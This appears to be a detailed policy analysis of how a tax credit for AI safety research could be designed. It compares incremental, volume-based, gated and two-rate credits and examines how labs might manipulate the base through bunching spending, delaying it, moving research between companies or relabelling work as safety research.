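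| Method | Before loss of deductions | After, at the 35% tax rate | After, at the 21% tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular credit, base above the minimum | 20% | 13% | 15.8% |
| Regular credit, minimum base | 10% | 6.5% | 7.9% |
| ASC | 7.6% | 5.0% | 6.0% |

Weighting Treasury's three rates by the spending under each method gives an overall rate of about 5.7 percent. Dividing by 0.65 to reverse the adjustment for lost deductions gives 8.7 percent, close to the Congressional Research Service's figure. Most of the gap probably comes from contract research. Treasury measures the credit per dollar of qualified research expenses, while the Congressional Research Service also accounts for the 35 percent of contract payments that earn no credit.

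The credit rate for a company at the minimum base can be stated as a share of research spending or of after-tax cost. At a 21 percent tax rate, $100 of deductible research costs the company $79 after tax, and the credit is worth $7.90, which is 7.9 percent of spending and 10 percent of after-tax cost. At a 35 percent tax rate, the research would cost $65 and the credit would be worth $6.50, again 10 percent of after-tax cost. Estimates of how much extra research the credit causes should use the 10 percent figure, because the user-cost elasticity is defined in terms of after-tax cost. The 7.9 percent figure measures the company's tax saving as a share of its spending.

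The loss of deductions mostly did not apply in tax years beginning in 2022, 2023 and 2024, so older rates that include it do not fit those years. The 2025 tax law restored the loss of deductions.

Treasury also adjusts for credits that companies use late or never use. Many companies owe too little tax to use their credit at once, and roughly half of the credits earned in a year went unused in that year. Companies can generally carry unused credits back one year or forward up to 20. Treasury estimates that the delayed and unused credits reduce the present value to 82 percent of face value, which lowers the 2013 rates to 10.7 percent above the minimum, 5.3 percent at the minimum and 4.1 percent under the ASC.

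### The flat-credit alternative

The Congressional Research Service offers an alternative, a flat credit of about 8.2 percent, which would create about the same overall incentive as the present credit. Companies would no longer need to keep records from the 1980s or calculate how this year's research affects their bases for the next three years.

The change would cut the rate from 10 percent to 8.2 percent for companies at the minimum base, and the marginal rate from 20 percent to 8.2 percent for the few above it. A company using the ASC with steady research spending would gain, since its average rate would rise from 7 percent to 8.2 percent. The fast-growing lab would receive 8.2 percent of its spending instead of 12 percent, but would have a slightly stronger incentive to do more research.

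A single rate would also treat similar projects alike. Under the present rules, three companies considering the same experiment could face marginal effective rates of 20, 10 and 7.6 percent because their past spending differed. Treasury argues that this distributes research inefficiently, since the companies with the highest rates are unlikely to have the most socially valuable projects.

The Obama administration's fiscal year 2017 budget proposed a smaller change. It would have repealed the regular credit and raised the ASC rate from 14 to 18 percent, so that the marginal effective rate under the ASC roughly matched the 10 percent that companies at the minimum already received. Companies would no longer have needed records from the 1980s, and the base would still have been a rolling one. At 5 percent interest, a company with steady research spending would have had a marginal effective rate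 of 9.8 percent and an average rate of 9 percent, so the base would still have done little to direct the money towards extra research.

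## Eligibility gates, two-rate credits and other bases for a safety credit

The most specific proposal for an AI safety credit is a short memo from March 2025 by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Developers would receive a 25 percent credit for research in eight areas: AI security, AI safety, alignment, transparency, governance, data privacy, fairness, and how people and AI systems work together. They would have to publish their findings, with redactions where publication would create a security risk, and maintain a public framework explaining how they assess risks and respond to incidents. The credit would expire after ten years.

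Under what ARI calls a "maintenance of effort provision", the developer's spending in the eight areas must also exceed what it spent the year before. Haykel says this ensures that the credit encourages new spending instead of subsidizing existing work. Whether it would do so depends on which spending earns the 25 percent credit.

### Why ARI's condition is a gate and not a base

In Haykel's example, a developer with $40 million of qualifying research gets a $10 million credit, which is 25 percent of all its qualifying spending. Haykel doesn't give the previous year's spending, which would be needed to calculate an incremental credit. Axios also reported the condition as a test for getting the credit at all. ARI's rule is therefore an eligibility gate, which gives a developer credit on all its qualifying spending if that spending passes a threshold, and no credit otherwise.

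The table shows what a lab would receive this year at a 25 percent rate if it spent $40 million last year. All calculations in this section are illustrative and treat the $10 million in Haykel's example as a true credit, not as exempt income.

| Spending this year | Eligibility gate | Incremental credit | Volume-based credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $39.9m | $0 | $0 | $9.975m |
| $40.1m | $10.025m | $25,000 | $10.025m |
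| $50m | $12.5m | $2.5m | $12.5m |

Congress could still turn the idea into an incremental credit, which would match the purpose Haykel describes. But the credit would then have a rolling one-year base, which is even worse than the 1981 base. An extra $1 million of research would earn $250,000 now and reduce the next year's credit by $250,000. At 5 percent interest, the marginal effective rate would be about 1.2 percent. In the last year of the ten-year limit, the rate would jump to 25 percent because there would be no later credit to lose, giving labs a good reason to delay research until then.

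The gate gives a much stronger incentive but costs much more. A lab that expects to grow every year will pass each threshold anyway, so it earns the full 25 cents on an extra dollar and loses no credit later. For that lab, the gate is a volume-based credit. If the lab would have raised its spending from $40 million to $60 million without the credit, it collects a $15 million windfall.

A lab with steady spending can pass the gate by adding very little. Suppose it would have kept spending $40 million a year and has no other projects worth funding, even with the credit covering a quarter of the cost. It raises its budget by $100,000 each year to keep qualifying. Over ten years it does $5.5 million of extra research and collects about $101 million, an additionality ratio of 0.05. A lab with better projects would add more research, but about the same amount as it would under an ordinary volume-based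 credit.

It might not have to add any research. Neither ARI nor Haykel mentions adjusting the threshold for inflation. If pay and other costs rise by 3 percent, the same work costs $41.2 million and earns a $10.3 million credit.

The gate mainly affects cuts. ARI's leading example of the problem is a cut. OpenAI announced in 2023 that it would give 20 percent of its computing power to a new safety team, then disbanded the team less than a year later. Under the gate, a lab that spent $40 million last year and now wants to spend $32 million could add $8 million of research and collect $10 million, so it would come out ahead even if the extra research were worthless to it. In general, a 25 percent gate makes it profitable to cancel any planned cut of less than a quarter.

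The threshold may not prevent deeper cuts. A lab that wants to halve its budget would have to spend another $20 million to collect a $10 million credit, so it may well forgo the credit. The next year's threshold then falls to $20 million, and the lab qualifies again by spending slightly more than that. For this reason, a lab might also alternate between years of high and low spending.

So ARI's condition would protect existing safety budgets against modest cuts, which has some value, but it would do little to limit windfalls. It would also preserve some research that the lab had judged not worth doing. The publication requirement is a partial check on this, since outsiders could at least see what research the money funded.

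### The Eyal-Cohen and Arbel credit

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a tax credit for AI safety research, tax incentives for people who buy secure AI products, and a way to take back tax benefits from unsafe developers. Neither their abstract nor Arbel's later summary gives a rate or a base for the credit. Arbel argues that the credit would change how labs allocate staff and computing power.

Eyal and Arbel's *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025) was an earlier draft of the article. The tax scholar Doron Narotzki, who reviewed it, says the credit would cover alignment research, testing against malicious attacks, work to make AI decisions understandable, and training staff in secure design. He doesn't mention a base for the credit either.

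The precedents don't settle whether a safety credit needs a base. Arbel names the general research credit as the model and the Orphan Drug Act as a notable success. The general research credit, Section 41, pays on spending above a base, while the orphan drug credit pays 25 percent of all qualifying clinical testing costs. The orphan drug credit could do without a base because, on Arbel's account, the market had effectively abandoned drugs for rare diseases. If companies would have spent almost nothing without the credit, the correct base is close to zero and there is little windfall to avoid. The same reasoning could apply to safety research that labs neglect, but not to research they already fund.

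Narotzki reports that Eyal and Arbel's draft would begin with broad categories of safety spending that officials can verify, and refine them as the field matures. This is sensible, but it creates a problem for any credit that compares this year's spending with an earlier year's. Suppose Congress adds a category in which a lab already spends $15 million. The lab's qualifying spending rises from $40 million to $55 million, and the lab passes ARI's gate without spending any more on safety. To prevent this, the lab would have to recalculate its past spending under each new definition.

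A clawback is also a kind of gate, but it applies after the research and depends on results. Under the draft, a company could lose its credits if its systems later caused a significant safety failure. A lab that saw a 10 percent chance of losing a 25 percent credit would value it at 22.5 percent. This slightly weakens the incentive to spend but gives the lab a reason to care whether its safety research works.

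### Two-rate credits

Some countries combine a volume-based credit with an incremental one, a design that Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues, in *How Effective Are R&D Tax Incentives?*, call hybrid. The company earns a low rate, a, on all qualifying spending and a further rate, b, on the part above a base:

Two-rate credit = a × S + b × (S − B) when S is greater than B, and otherwise a × S

Spain's corporate tax law (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2014, updated text) gives a credit of 25 percent on research spending up to the company's average over the previous two years and 42 percent on spending above it. In the formula, a is 25 percent and b is 17 percent. The law adds a credit of 17 percent of pay for qualified researchers who work only on research and development, so the stated rate on their pay can reach 59 percent.

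Portugal pays 32.5 percent on all research spending and another 50 percent on the increase over previous years, according to Invest in Spain's *Comparison of national incentives in Europe*. An extra euro of research spending can therefore earn 82.5 cents. Appelt and colleagues put the limit on the incremental part at €1.5 million as of 2019. A frontier lab would reach a limit of that size almost immediately, and any further spending would earn only the 32.5 percent volume-based credit.

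Spain and Portugal both use a rolling base, so their rates on increases are much less generous than they look. In Spain, an extra euro of research spending above the two-year average earns 42 cents. It then raises the average by 50 cents in each of the next two years, so 50 cents of spending earns the 25 percent rate instead of the 42 percent rate, and the company loses 8.5 cents each year. The table gives the results at 5 percent interest, leaving out Spain's supplement and Portugal's limit.

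| | Spain | Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Rate on all spending | 25% | 32.5% |
| Stated rate on an increase | 42% | 82.5% |
| Marginal effective rate, spending above the average | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| Marginal effective rate, spending temporarily below it | 9.2% | −14.0% |

For a company with steady spending, Spain's higher rate adds only 1.2 percentage points to the incentive from a plain 25 percent credit. Portugal's higher rate adds 3.5 points.

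The last row shows a company that falls below its average this year but expects to be above it in the next two. In Spain, the low rate is enough to keep the incentive positive. In Portugal, the company earns 32.5 cents on an extra euro now and gives up about 46 cents later, so it would do better to wait. A legislature can avoid this by keeping the additional rate, b, no higher than the low rate, a.

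The alternative is to pair the two rates with a fixed base. Italy's incremental credit of 2015 to 2019 used a recent one, which Appelt and colleagues list as the company's average research spending in 2012 to 2014. Nothing a company did while the credit ran could raise that base. A fixed base becomes outdated, but that matters less if the credit is short-lived. Ten years, as ARI suggests, would be too long for an AI lab whose research budget might double in a single year.

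With a fixed base, the low rate still gives a lab some incentive if its spending falls below the base. Suppose a lab would spend $100 million without a credit and does 1 percent more research for each 1 percent cut in cost. Congress offers a credit of 5 percent on all safety spending and another 15 percent on spending above the base.

If the base is correctly set at $100 million, the lab spends $120 million and receives $9 million from the two-rate credit. A 20 percent incremental credit would produce the same research for $4 million, and a 20 percent volume-based credit would cost $24 million. If Congress mistakenly sets the base at $130 million, the incremental credit has no effect, but the two-rate credit still leads the lab to spend $105 million, at a cost of $5.25 million. The two-rate credit therefore costs Congress $5 million more than the incremental credit when the base is right,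 but keeps a quarter of the incentive when the base is far too high. This seems a fair price, since nobody knows what a fast-growing lab would have spent on safety without a credit.

### The base for university research

Congress has already set a separate base for one narrow category of research. Section 41(e) covers corporate payments to universities and certain other nonprofits for basic research, meaning research without a specific commercial objective. The credit is 20 percent of payments above a base. The Congressional Research Service counts it as one of four credits in Section 41, and only the regular credit and the alternative simplified credit are widely used.

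The base has two parts:

Base = minimum amount + maintenance-of-effort amount

For a company that existed in the early 1980s, the minimum amount is at least 1 percent of its average yearly research spending in the three tax years before 1984. The maintenance-of-effort amount depends on the company's general gifts to universities. If those gifts have fallen below their inflation-adjusted average for the same three years, the shortfall goes into the base.

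Suppose a company's minimum amount is $1 million and its general gifts to universities used to average $2 million in today's money. This year it pays universities $5 million for basic research and still gives them $2 million in general gifts. Its base is $1 million and its credit is $800,000. If it moves $1 million from gifts to research contracts, its payments rise to $6 million, but its base rises to $2 million. The credit stays at $800,000, so the company gains nothing by renaming money that universities were already receiving.

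A safety credit could use the same rule. If the credit covered only a lab's own research, the lab might cut its grants to independent safety researchers and spend the money in-house to claim the credit. Adding the amount of the cut to the lab's base would remove that incentive.

Although ARI uses the same phrase, its provision works very differently. A company that falls $100,000 short under Section 41(e) has $100,000 more in its base and loses $20,000 of credit. A lab that falls $100,000 short under ARI's gate loses about $10 million. Congress could soften ARI's gate by subtracting the shortfall from the spending that earns credit:

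Credit = 25% × (this year's spending − any shortfall from last year's)

A lab that spent $40 million last year and $39.9 million this year would receive $9.95 million instead of nothing. At $30 million it would receive $5 million, and at $20 million nothing. Between $20 million and $40 million, each additional dollar of spending would add 50 cents to the credit, so the lab would still have a strong reason not to cut. This removes the cliff but not the windfall, because a growing lab would still collect 25 percent of all its safety spending.

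Section 41(e) is a precedent for the mechanism but doesn't show that it works. Few companies use the credit, and its base depends on spending from more than forty years ago. A company too young to have that history must use a base of at least half its current payments, so an extra dollar of payments adds at most 10 cents to the Section 41(e) credit. Payments below the base still count as contract research for the ordinary credit. For a young AI lab, the Section 41(e) credit therefore works mostly like a flat-rate credit, despite its specialized base.

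### A share of total research as the base

Instead of looking to the past, Congress could tie the base to the size of a lab's current research program. For example, it could offer 25 percent on safety research above 5 percent of all the lab's research:

Credit = 25% × (safety research − 5% × total research)

An extra dollar of safety research adds a dollar to both safety spending and total research spending, so the lab earns 25 cents minus 1.25 cents, or 23.75 cents. An extra dollar of other research adds only to the total, so it costs the lab 1.25 cents. Moving a dollar from other research to safety leaves the total unchanged and earns the lab the full 25 cents. These rates and the 5 percent share are illustrative.

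A lab that spends $2 billion on research, including $120 million on safety, would have a base of $100 million and receive a $5 million credit. Its average rate would be about 4.2 percent, but its marginal effective rate would be 23.75 percent, because safety spending this year doesn't affect next year's base. That is far more incentive per dollar of cost than most companies get from Section 41. The lab would also need no old records, and its base would grow as the lab grew.

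The charge on other research is small. The alternative simplified credit pays about 7.6 cents on the same dollar, so the lab would still receive a net subsidy for that research. This fits fairly well with Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's view that tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making other AI research unprofitable.

But the charge could be large in a year with a very large training run. If the lab spent another $500 million on computing to train its most powerful system, and this counted as research, its base would rise to $125 million. The lab would lose its whole $5 million credit and the incentive it gave to do a little more safety research.

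A lab's base would depend heavily on how the credit defines total research. Section 41 counts computer rental, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the cost of buying equipment generally doesn't qualify. If the credit used the same definition, a lab that owns its data centers would report less research spending, and so have a lower base, than a lab that rents identical machines.

The hardest choice is what minimum share to require. According to Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, labs spend tens to hundreds of times as much on capabilities as on safety. A lab falls below a 5 percent share once it spends more than 19 times as much on other research as on safety, so many labs might get nothing. If the $2 billion lab spent $40 million on safety, it would have to add more than $63 million in safety spending before it earned any credit. It would probably ignore the offer, although it is the kind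 of lab a government would most want to influence.

Lowering the share to 1 percent would bring that lab in. But it would also raise the credit for the lab that spends $120 million from $5 million to $25 million, while hardly changing its incentive. Congress could instead base each lab's share on its own record, as it did with research and sales in 1989, but this would mean relying on old records, with the burden and errors they bring. Or it could keep the 5 percent share and pay a low rate on all safety research below it. If the credit paid 5 percent on all safety research and another 20 percent on spending above the share, the lab that spends $40 million would receive $2 million and earn 5 cents on its next dollar of safety research.

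## How firms can manipulate the base

A lab can earn more from an incremental credit without doing more research by widening the gap on paper between its spending and its base. It can bunch its spending into alternate years, hold spending down before the credit starts, move research from one company to another, or change what it calls safety research. The illustrative calculations in this section ignore interest and assume the lab owes enough tax to use its credit.

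### Bunching research into alternate years

Two labs might each average $60 million a year in spending on safety research. One spends that amount every year, while the other has alternated between $40 million and $80 million for several years.

| Credit | Steady lab, over two years | Alternating lab, over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 formula, 25 percent | $0 | $6.7m |
| Previous-year gate, 25 percent | $0 | $20m |
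| Alternative simplified credit (ASC), 14 percent | $8.4m | $8.4m |
| Volume-based credit, 10 percent | $12m | $12m |

Under the 1981 formula, the steady lab's base always equals its spending, so it earns no credit. When the alternating lab spends $80 million, its spending in the previous three years was $40 million, $80 million and $40 million, which gives a base of $53.3 million and a credit of $6.7 million. The next year it spends $40 million, which is below its base, and earns no credit. Alternating still earns more than steady spending because the lab doesn't owe the Treasury anything for the shortfall.

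The ASC also has a rolling base, but it gives the two labs the same average credit. Its base is only half of the three-year average, so the alternating lab has a base of $26.7 million in a high year and $33.3 million in a low one, and earns credits of about $7.5 million and $0.9 million. The steady lab earns $4.2 million each year. Because the alternating lab's spending never falls below its base, an extra dollar in any year adds 14 cents to that year's credit and reduces later credits by a total of 7 cents. Moving a dollar from one year to the next therefore changes only the timing of the lab's credit.

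Wider swings in spending do increase the credit under the ASC. A lab that alternated between $20 million and $100 million a year would fall below its base in the low years but collect $10.7 million every two years. If it did no research in the low years, it would get only the 6 percent rate for companies that had no qualifying research in a recent year, or $7.2 million on $120 million of spending. But it could avoid that rate and collect $13.8 million by spending $1 million in the low years and $119 million in the high years.

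A fixed base doesn't prevent bunching either. With a 20 percent credit and a fixed base of $60 million, the steady lab would earn nothing and the alternating lab would earn $4 million every two years. With a fixed base of $40 million, each would earn $8 million over two years. Bunching increases the credit when the base is close to normal spending, which is where the base of an incremental credit should be. Congress could add any shortfall to the next year's base, so that the alternating lab would face a base of $80 million in its high year and earn nothing. But a lab recovering from a genuinely bad year would also face a high base, and might have no incentive to rebuild its safety team quickly.

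The previous-year gate pays the most for bunching, but a lab could collect even more by shifting much less of its spending between years. Suppose a lab that has been spending $60 million a year has $600 million to spend over the next ten years. If it spends $59.1 million in the first year and raises its spending by $200,000 each year after that, it fails the gate once, passes it nine times, and collects about $135 million without doing any additional research. Alternating between $40 million and $80 million would bring in $100 million.

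A lab can't hire and dismiss half its safety researchers every year. It could more easily move a large computing job from December to January, or pay a contractor early. Paying early doesn't help under the Internal Revenue Code's *Credit for increasing research activities*, because prepaid contract research counts in the year when the contractor does the work. Companies also can't shrink the base by changing their accounting year so that one base year lasts only a few months. The ASC regulations in the IRS's *Alternative Simplified Credit Under Section 41(c)(5)* (2011) scale up spending in a short year to a full year, so $12 million spent in a 73-day tax year would count as $60 million.

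There is little direct evidence on how often companies bunch research to earn a credit. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied a tax cut that depended on research as a share of sales. A company could qualify by delaying some of its sales, but they found no sign that companies did this. Companies may be more willing to delay computing jobs, because this may not annoy customers the way delaying sales does.

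### Waiting for the credit to start

A lab that expects a credit can also hold down its spending beforehand. Suppose it plans to hire a safety team for $10 million a year and expects Congress to introduce a ten-year, 25 percent incremental credit next year. If it waits a year to hire the team, it loses a year of research but may get a lower base. The table applies if the lab's spending stays above the base throughout.

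| Base | Total gain from waiting a year |
|---|---|
| Fixed base: this year's spending | $25m |
| Fixed base: average of this year and the previous two | $8.3m |
| Rolling base: average of the previous three years | $2.5m |
| Rolling base: previous year | $2.5m |
| Fixed base: years before anyone proposed the credit | $0 |

A lab has the strongest reason to delay spending when the base is fixed and includes a year that the lab can still change, because the low figure then stays in the base for the whole life of the credit. Under a previous-year gate, the lab would need to delay very little spending. If it would otherwise spend $60 million both this year and next, it could delay $100,000 of work until next year and then collect a credit of about $15 million.

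These gains depend on the credit becoming law. If the lab thought there was a 10 percent chance of that, its expected gain would be $2.5 million rather than $25 million, and a competitor might hire the researchers in the meantime. Few labs are likely to postpone safety work because of a memo from an advocacy group. The risk of such delays would grow once a bill was close to passing.

The remedy is to use base years that ended before anyone announced the credit. Congress did this with the 1989 base, but the original credit was only partly protected. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Base period research expense* (2013), a company's first base was its spending in the preceding year. For a company that used the calendar year, that was 1980, which ended before Congress passed the law in August 1981. But later bases included 1981 and later years, when companies already knew about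 the credit.

For a safety credit, 2024 is the last full year before Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published its memo. Labs could not lower a 2024 base by delaying their spending, but the base would soon be out of date. A lab that spent $20 million on safety in 2024 and doubled its spending every year would spend $160 million in 2027. A 25 percent credit with a $20 million base would then pay it $35 million, an average rate of about 22 percent, which is close to the 25 percent it would get from a volume-based credit. The lab would also have to document what it did in 2024.

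In 1995 GAO suggested that Congress could require a review of the research credit's base, with adjustments as needed. This would keep the base more accurate, but if labs could predict which years the next review would use, they would have a reason to hold down spending in those years. Congress could reduce the problem by using only years that ended before it announced the review, though labs would probably work out the pattern after two or three reviews.

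A volume-based credit has no base to lower, but a lab might still postpone spending until the credit takes effect. Under a 10 percent credit, delaying $10 million of research until after the start date would earn the lab a one-time $1 million. Congress could prevent this by making the credit cover spending from the day a member introduces the bill.

### Moving research between companies

Suppose a lab has spent $60 million a year on safety research for several years, so it earns nothing from a 25 percent credit on spending above its three-year average base. It then moves its safety researchers into a new subsidiary. If the tax authority treated the subsidiary as a separate company with a base of zero, the subsidiary would collect $15 million in its first year for the same people doing the same work.

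A minimum base would reduce the gain but not remove it. Under the 1981 formula, the years before a new company existed counted as years of zero spending, so its base was the minimum, half of its current spending. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a new company that spends $80 on research has a base of $40 and earns a credit of $10. Under this formula, the lab's subsidiary would collect $7.5 million.

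Section 41 prevents this by treating related companies as a single taxpayer. For corporate groups, the rule generally applies above 50 percent common ownership, so it covers more companies than the Internal Revenue Code's general definition of such groups, which uses 80 percent. The companies combine their current and past spending, calculate one credit and divide it among themselves. Because the group shares one base, the lab's past spending still counts when the subsidiary claims its share of the credit.

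The rule also stops a group from claiming the credit for companies that expand their research while ignoring those that cut back. In an IRS example, one of three related companies has stopped doing research. The figures below treat the example's units as millions of dollars.

| | Average of previous three years | This year | ASC if calculated separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company Q | $10m | $0 | $0 |
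| Company R | $20m | $20m | $1.4m |
| Company S | $10m | $30m | $3.5m |
| Whole group | $40m | $50m | $4.9m |

The group's combined credit is 14 percent of the difference between $50 million and $20 million, or $4.2 million. The group loses $700,000 because Q's shortfall counts against the growth at S. Without the rule, a lab could close a safety program in one subsidiary, open an identical one in another, and claim the second as new research.

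Buying a company raises a similar problem. If the lab spending $60 million bought a start-up that spent $12 million a year on safety, its spending would rise to $72 million. With a fixed base of $60 million, a 25 percent credit would give it $3 million a year, even though the two companies together did no more research than before. Section 41 therefore adds the start-up's past spending to the buyer's. In the year of the purchase, the buyer adds only a share of it, based on the number of days left in the tax year.

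A company that sells a research unit can subtract the unit's past spending from its own, but only if it gives the buyer the information needed to make the adjustment. This condition is sensible because the seller has the records and might otherwise have no reason to share them.

The lab could also exploit the subtraction by selling a $20 million safety team, which would lower its fixed base from $60 million to $40 million, and then hiring the buyer to do the same research under contract. If 65 percent of contract payments counted, as they generally do under Section 41, the lab would have $53 million of qualifying spending and earn a credit of $3.25 million. The Internal Revenue Code limits this by adding past spending back to the seller's base if the seller pays the buyer for research within three tax years after the sale. As written, however, this rule applies only to the fixed-base percentage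 in the regular credit. A safety credit with a different base would need its own version, probably one lasting longer than three years.

These rules depend on records that may be hard to find after several mergers. The Journal of Accountancy suggests that companies with a complex history of acquisitions and sales may benefit from the ASC, which looks back only three years. A shorter base period leaves fewer old deals to reconstruct, but it also lets the lab influence its base.

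The acquisition rule leaves a larger gap when researchers move without a sale. It applies when a company buys most of a business or a separate unit of one, and probably doesn't cover hiring individual researchers. Suppose a lab recruits safety researchers from a competitor at a cost of $10 million a year. With a fixed base, the lab earns another $2.5 million of credit each year. If the competitor stays above its own base, its credit falls by the same amount. But if it is already below its base, it has no credit to lose, so the Treasury pays an extra $2.5 million a year although the two labs together are doing no more research. This could happen often in AI safety, where labs compete for a small number of experienced people. Under a volume-based credit, the competitor would lose what the lab gained, as long as both could use the credit.

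### Relabelling other work as safety research

Relabelling can increase a volume-based credit as well as an incremental one. Suppose a lab does $40 million of research each year that is clearly safety research, and another $30 million that could reasonably be classified either way. It counts only the $40 million in its base years and the full $70 million once the credit begins. A 25 percent credit on the difference pays the lab $7.5 million a year, although its research hasn't changed.

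Much of an AI lab's work could fall into this borderline category. The same evaluation team may test whether a model can help someone make a weapon and whether it writes better code than a competitor's model. Interpretability research can expose dangerous behavior and also help engineers find out why a model performs badly. Both ARI's memo and Haykel's explanation of it list interpretability as qualifying research without any test of its purpose.

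The spending that firms could most profitably relabel may be in post-training, when developers teach a pretrained model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A lab that spent $400 million a year on post-training could call 5 percent of it safety research in the base year and 15 percent later. Its safety spending would appear to rise from $20 million to $60 million, and a 25 percent incremental credit would pay it $10 million.

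Section 41 excludes routine quality-control testing and research done after commercial production begins. Copying these exclusions would prevent a lab from claiming the credit for ordinary product testing, but it might also exclude valuable safety work. Some dangerous behavior appears only after a model's release, and a good safety test may become routine because the lab runs it on every new model. Congress would have to decide whether to subsidize such work before it could write a usable definition.

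### The consistency rule

Section 41 requires a company to use the same definition of research spending for its base years as for the year of the claim. The Treasury regulation, which FindLaw publishes, gives two examples. In one, the legal definition of research became narrower after 1985, so the company must remove $40 of spending that no longer qualifies from its base-year total, reducing it from $720 to $680. In the other, the company claims a type of expense for the first time and must add similar expenses to its base years. The rule applies even if the deadline for correcting those old tax returns has passed.

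If the lab with $30 million of borderline research followed this rule, its base would rise from $40 million to $70 million and the gain from relabelling would disappear. Under the ASC, it would still keep half of the gain, because only half of past spending counts towards the base. Relabelling $30 million would earn it $4.2 million in the first year if it didn't relabel its earlier spending, and $2.1 million if it did so for all three earlier years. A 10 percent volume-based credit has no base to correct, so relabelling would earn the lab $3 million every year.

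The rule also matters little for companies at the minimum base. The IRS's *Audit Techniques Guide* (2005) told auditors that correcting the base years might have little or no effect on these companies' credits. Nearly all corporations using the regular credit are at the minimum, so the IRS has had little reason to check their old records.

Where the base does matter, the company has to prove what it spent. The guide says a company can't estimate its base-year research from recent figures. It cites Research, Inc., which claimed the credit for a type of project it had also carried out in its base years. The company had destroyed the records of what those earlier projects cost, and a federal court refused the credit in 1995.

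The text of Section 41 applies the consistency rule only to the fixed-base percentage. The IRS extended the rule by regulation to the three earlier years that the ASC uses. A bill before Congress in 2015 would have written a similar rule into the law for a base built on a three-year average. If Congress gave a safety credit any historical base, it should put the consistency rule in the statute to avoid disputes about whether it applies.

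Even a clear rule would be hard to apply to AI safety. Labs have had no tax reason to record safety research separately from other AI research, so a lab would have to reconstruct its base years from payroll records, project documents and employees' memories. It would gain from finding as little safety research as possible in those years. An auditor could check that a researcher worked at the lab in 2024, but would struggle to tell whether a month spent on post-training made the model safer or only more useful.

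The disputes would probably get worse whenever the definition of safety research changed. GAO reported that companies and the IRS already disagreed over the evidence needed to support ordinary research claims, especially when the law had changed years after a company recorded its expenses. ARI would let the Treasury and the IRS define safety research, and they could change the definition more easily than Congress could change a statute.

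As a partial solution, labs could submit an inventory of their research projects before their first claim. Officials would classify base-year and current projects together, using the same definition. A lab that wanted to count a current evaluation project as safety research would then have to count the project's base-year predecessor too. This could work reasonably well for stable teams, but less well for researchers who divide their time between safety and product work.

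### Evidence from China and Canada

The best evidence on relabelling comes from China's InnoCom program, which taxes the profits of qualifying high-technology companies at 15 percent. The normal rate was 33 percent for domestic companies before 2008 and 25 percent afterwards. One of the main conditions is a minimum ratio of research spending to sales. The minimum was 5 percent for every company before 2008, and has since been 3, 4 or 6 percent, with the lowest requirement for the largest companies. The ratio only helps determine whether a company is eligible, and a company that qualifies pays the lower rate on all its profits.

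Chen and colleagues used confidential tax returns to see how companies responded, and found that many reported research spending just above the threshold. They estimated that in 2011 the program raised reported research spending by 25 percent at large companies, 17 percent at medium-sized companies and 10 percent at small ones.

They then checked whether the research was real. Chinese companies report research as part of their administrative expenses, so a company can easily report office costs as research. Other administrative expenses fell sharply at the same thresholds where reported research jumped. The researchers fitted a model of companies' choices to these patterns and estimated that 24.2 percent of reported research was relabelled. They also estimated that doubling real research would raise a company's productivity by 9 percent.

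Relabelling could be very profitable in China. In 2011, a company with sales of 300 million yuan, profits of 30 million and research spending of 7.5 million, or 2.5 percent of sales, could reach the 3 percent threshold by relabelling 1.5 million yuan as research. This would save it 3 million yuan in tax, or two yuan for each yuan relabelled. By comparison, a 25 percent credit with no threshold would give a lab at most 25 cents per dollar relabelled. Rao and Simcoe regard the Chinese estimate as a likely upper bound for countries with weaker incentives and stronger audits.

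Evidence from Canada is less worrying. Agrawal, Rosell and Simcoe (2020) studied tax data on 7,239 very small firms there from 2000 to 2007. Using an approach similar to the Chinese study's, they could not reject the hypothesis of no relabelling. Some may still have occurred, because a test can miss a modest amount. The firms' average revenue was only about $1.2 million, so they are a poor guide to a frontier lab with a large tax department.

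Neither study involved a credit for one kind of research within a larger research program. In China, companies relabelled expenses listed next to research in their accounts. At an AI lab, the expenses closest to safety research are for other AI research, which costs far more. A lab that spent $40 million on safety and $2 billion on other research could double its reported safety spending by relabelling 2 percent of the other research. Relabelling would therefore probably be a serious risk for a safety credit, but the 24.2 percent figure can't show how common it would be.

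In the Chinese study, Chen and colleagues also found that a gate may produce more research for its cost than an ordinary credit when relabelling is common, though the ordinary credit does better when companies have little reason to relabel. Fewer companies apply under a gate, so officials can examine each one more closely. This advantage would probably be small for AI safety, because there are only a few frontier labs and the IRS could examine all of them under any design.

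### Would labs bother?

Arbel accepts that safety research is difficult to distinguish from work on capabilities, and proposes audits and outside attestation in response. But he doubts that labs would exploit this difficulty much. He argues that they already have strong reasons to spend as much as they can on capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy into that work would be "economically irrational", particularly given the risk to their reputation.

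A lab can claim a safety credit for other research by relabelling work it would have done anyway. The credit is unlikely to pay for more capability research at a lab that spends $2 billion on other research, because another $10 million probably wouldn't change its plans. But if the lab described 2 percent of that research as safety work on its tax return, a 25 percent credit would give it $10 million a year under a volume-based design, and possibly as much under an incremental one if it left the work out of its base. Even if the IRS rejected half of the claim, the remaining $5 million would more than cover the accounting costs.

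Arbel also wants the credit to influence where a research director assigns the next team of engineers. A credit large enough to do that would also influence how the firm's tax department describes the team's work, since changing a description is much easier than moving engineers.

Concern for its reputation might deter a lab from obvious fraud, such as claiming the whole cost of training a new model. It would do less to deter claims for borderline work, because the lab could defend its description and the public doesn't normally see corporate tax returns. Arbel himself says companies can, in principle, game tax credits.

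ARI's publication requirement might be a better deterrent. If a lab had to publish the findings from everything it claimed, it would hesitate to relabel a post-training method as safety research when that method gave it an advantage over competitors. Labs could still relabel borderline work with little commercial value, and ARI would let them redact findings for security reasons. Labs might also not claim the credit for genuine safety research they wanted to keep secret.

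A summary of Eyal and Arbel's draft on Arbel's website lists further safeguards, including detailed safety documentation, the IRS's experience with research claims, and industry benchmarks. The documentation would help most if labs prepared it while they did the research. Benchmarks would be less useful because, as Arbel acknowledges, scores on safety benchmarks often rise as models become more capable. A lab could therefore make its model more capable and present the higher safety score as evidence that the work was safety research.

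## Payments to frontier labs for safety work they already fund

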